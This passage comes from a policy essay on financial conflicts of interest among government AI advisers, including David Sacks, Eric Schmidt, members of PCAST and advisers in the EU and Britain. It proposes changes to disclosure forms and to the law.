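In June 2025 the White House posted a memo about Sacks's AI interests. Citing the memo, Axios (2025) reported that he was apparently selling his holdings in companies that build foundational AI models and in hyperscalers, which run very large data centres. These holdings included xAI and Meta, and he also sold shares in Amazon.

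These sales dealt with the most obvious conflicts but left him with stakes in hundreds of smaller companies. In November 2025 the New York Times published its own count of his technology investments. According to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*, the newspaper found 708, of which 449 (about 63%) had ties to AI and 20 to cryptocurrency.

Most of the AI companies were hard to recognise from the filings. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* describes 438 investments in software or hardware companies that present themselves as AI businesses. If all 438 are among the 449, searching the filings for companies labelled "AI" could have turned up as few as 11. Filers should have to state what each company sells, because almost any software company can leave AI out of its label.

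The count shows how widely Sacks was invested, but not how much he stood to gain. At $1,000 each, the 449 stakes would total less than half a million dollars, while one early investment in a successful company could be worth far more than all the others combined. Some of the stakes belonged to Craft, so Sacks would receive only part of any profit. A company that only adds a chatbot to its product may also gain little from federal AI policy. A dollar total that listed Craft's stakes and Sacks's share of its profits separately would have been more useful than the count or a percentage.

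The dates are also incomplete. BitDegree reports that the Times noted that no sale date was given for some assets Sacks had promised to sell. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, says Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 American AI chips while he held shares in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The White House posted the AI memo the following month.

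This sequence does not prove a violation, because the White House may have granted the waiver before posting it, or an exemption may have covered the shares. But section 208 requires a waiver in advance, so a public record should show when the waiver took effect, which matters it covered and what the official still owned at the time.

### The argument over Sacks

Critics object both to David Sacks's ethics waivers and to the special government employee status that made them useful. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, who called them "sham ethics waivers," compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, and argued that they lacked rigorous and objective analysis. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly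 Serve* called on Sacks to resign and said Congress should reform or abolish the status.

Sacks denied having a conflict. He said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at a substantial cost to his net worth, and that he was losing money by doing the job. He plausibly did lose money on the investments he sold, especially since special government employees like him can't defer tax on sales that ethics officials require, as many other officials can. But he could still have gained on the investments he kept.

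He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. But according to the March memo, as Warren quotes it, the White House had consulted the office, and the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. According to her letter, the memo also acknowledged that Sacks's work could affect the value of his investments. He may have meant that the waivers resolved any conflict, but a waiver lets someone work despite an interest without removing it.

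Shontell makes the best case for Sacks's appointment. She argues that an experienced investor is likely to understand AI better than a career politician, and that this competence probably justifies some personal benefit. She adds that Sacks was unlikely to have gone to Washington mainly for money, since he was already worth about $2 billion. Sacks told her that think-tank scholars often have little understanding of how the technology industry works. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also defended him, but both ran AI developers that his policies could affect.

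Competence is a reason to grant a waiver, but not a reason to tell the public so little about what it covers. Shontell herself calls for "radical transparency". If the March memo had listed amounts in bands, the government would have had the same adviser, and his critics would have had better information.

Some reports went further than the evidence. SFist (2025) wrote that Sacks's investments had "hit the jackpot" over policies he helped to craft. The Times itself concluded that he had positioned himself "to profit from Mr. Trump's directives", as quoted in *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (Nusca, 2025). Neither account identifies a decision that he would have made differently without the investments. He might have favoured light regulation of AI anyway, and perhaps invested in AI because of the same beliefs.

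A separate question was whether Sacks had stayed within the 130-day limit. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached it on July 25, 2025. The letter from Warren and her colleagues was dated September 17, the 167th business day. Working half time, he would have reached about 84 days by then and about 130 over a full year, which leaves almost no margin. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks to stay within the limit, but the White House did not publish his count.

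Sacks left the position in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Craft also sold its stake in BitGo in 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. In June, Fortune headlines reported that Sacks had called a proposal for the government to take equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax". Public ownership could reduce the value of private stakes, so people reading an adviser's views on it need a current list of the adviser's holdings.

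### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI

Advisers can also buy new stakes while they serve. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, and it published its final report in 2021. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. Some were his own, but most came through venture firms that he or his family foundation had helped to finance.

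Schmidt had not disclosed these investments publicly. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said he had followed all of them. Congress had wanted people from the industry on the commission, whose members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, still considered the investments a conflict of interest.

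The commission recommended large increases in federal spending on AI research, which could help many AI companies, so spreading Schmidt's investments across 50 companies would have done little to reduce the conflict. His defenders could reply that his views on competition with China were well known, and that even a successful start-up would add little to a fortune of many billions of dollars. Both points bear on whether the investments influenced him, but readers of the commission's report could not weigh them without knowing that the investments existed.

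A single form filed at appointment would have missed every purchase he made afterwards. The chair of such a commission should file publicly and report each new private investment within 30 days, including investments by funds in which the chair is a large investor. For fund investments, the 30 days should start when the chair learns of the purchase, because a passive investor may not find out until months later.

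### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

The council that Sacks co-chairs has even closer ties to the industry. The Revolving Door Project counts 13 members and describes 12 of them as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI companies or projects. Its profile does not list each member's holdings, so readers cannot tell from it who has an interest in a particular recommendation.

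The members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Huang and Zuckerberg have very large stakes in the companies they are known for, and the companies report those stakes in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Andreessen's interests are harder to trace because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in developers such as OpenAI through private funds.

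If the members serve as special government employees, the exemption for outside employment could cover their salaries when the council considers rules for the whole industry. It would not cover their shares, so they would need a waiver whenever the council took up a particular matter that affected those shares, unless another exemption applied. The council could avoid many of these waivers by keeping to broad recommendations on science policy. Advice on chip exports or testing frontier models would be harder to treat as broad, because it affects an identifiable group of companies.

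A president has delegated to the White House counsel the power to grant waivers to presidential appointees on such committees. The counsel serves the president who chose the members, so outside readers have good reason to want the text of each waiver. But the agency has to supply it only on request, and a (b)(3) waiver for a member who files confidentially need not give amounts. Readers would learn little from even a complete list of Andreessen's funds unless it also named the developers those funds own.

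Industry executives can tell the president what a policy would do to their companies, and a technology council without them would be odd. The government could make their role clear by appointing some of them as representatives, but section 208 would then not apply to them at all. It would be better to keep them as special government employees and publish their interests with each report.

### Advisers in the European Union and Britain

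The EU requires more public disclosure. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement, including by alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts.

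An adviser with Sacks's holdings would struggle to meet the independence requirement, whatever their expertise. The EU can insist on independence more easily because the panel needs scientists more than investors. The article does not define "interest", so an expert could name a venture fund and omit the developers it owns unless the declaration form required them to be listed.

Britain relied more on individual arrangements. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's AI taskforce in 2023, he was an investor in many AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The government announced that he had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Covering safety tools was sensible, as the later controversy in California over Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan showed. But Hogarth had also co-founded a venture firm,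 Plural, and "personal holdings" does not clearly cover stakes held through a fund.

Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI in 2025. He also co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which invests in people before they have started a company and takes a stake in the companies they build. As with an incubator, a declaration that named only Entrepreneurs First would be accurate but would not show which AI companies might gain from his advice.

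### Which changes would have revealed the holdings

Without a new law, the White House could post every waiver on the day it takes effect and publish amounts in bands, with the adviser's consent where confidentiality rules require it. It could also make that consent a condition of appointment for the few people who advise the president on a whole industry. Congress would have to pass a law to give the public a right to see such reports, or to require that committee members' waivers include values.

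Some advisers would refuse these conditions. Venture capitalists have the strongest objection, because their contracts with funds may forbid them to reveal what the funds own. An adviser in this position could list the fund as undisclosed, count its full value as an AI interest, and stay out of matters that affect AI developers until the fund's manager allows its holdings to be published.

| Case | What was hard to see | Change to the form | Change to law or policy |
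|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Dollar values, AI companies labelled as software, and sale dates | List each fund's AI companies by what they sell, with value bands and the date exposure ended | Public reports for special government employees who advise the president on an industry, whatever their pay |
| Schmidt | Investments made during his term, many of them through other firms | Report new private investments within 30 days of learning about them | Public reports for the chairs of federal advisory commissions |
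| President's Council | Members' stakes through private funds, and any waivers for them | Name the developers behind each fund | Post waivers automatically and amend section 208(d) to require value bands |
| EU scientific panel | Developers owned by a fund that an expert declares | Ask for indirect interests by name | Define "interest" to include them |
| Hogarth and Clifford | Stakes held through Plural and Entrepreneurs First | List the AI companies in each firm's portfolio and the adviser's share of profits | Apply any duty to sell or recuse to indirect holdings as well as personal ones |
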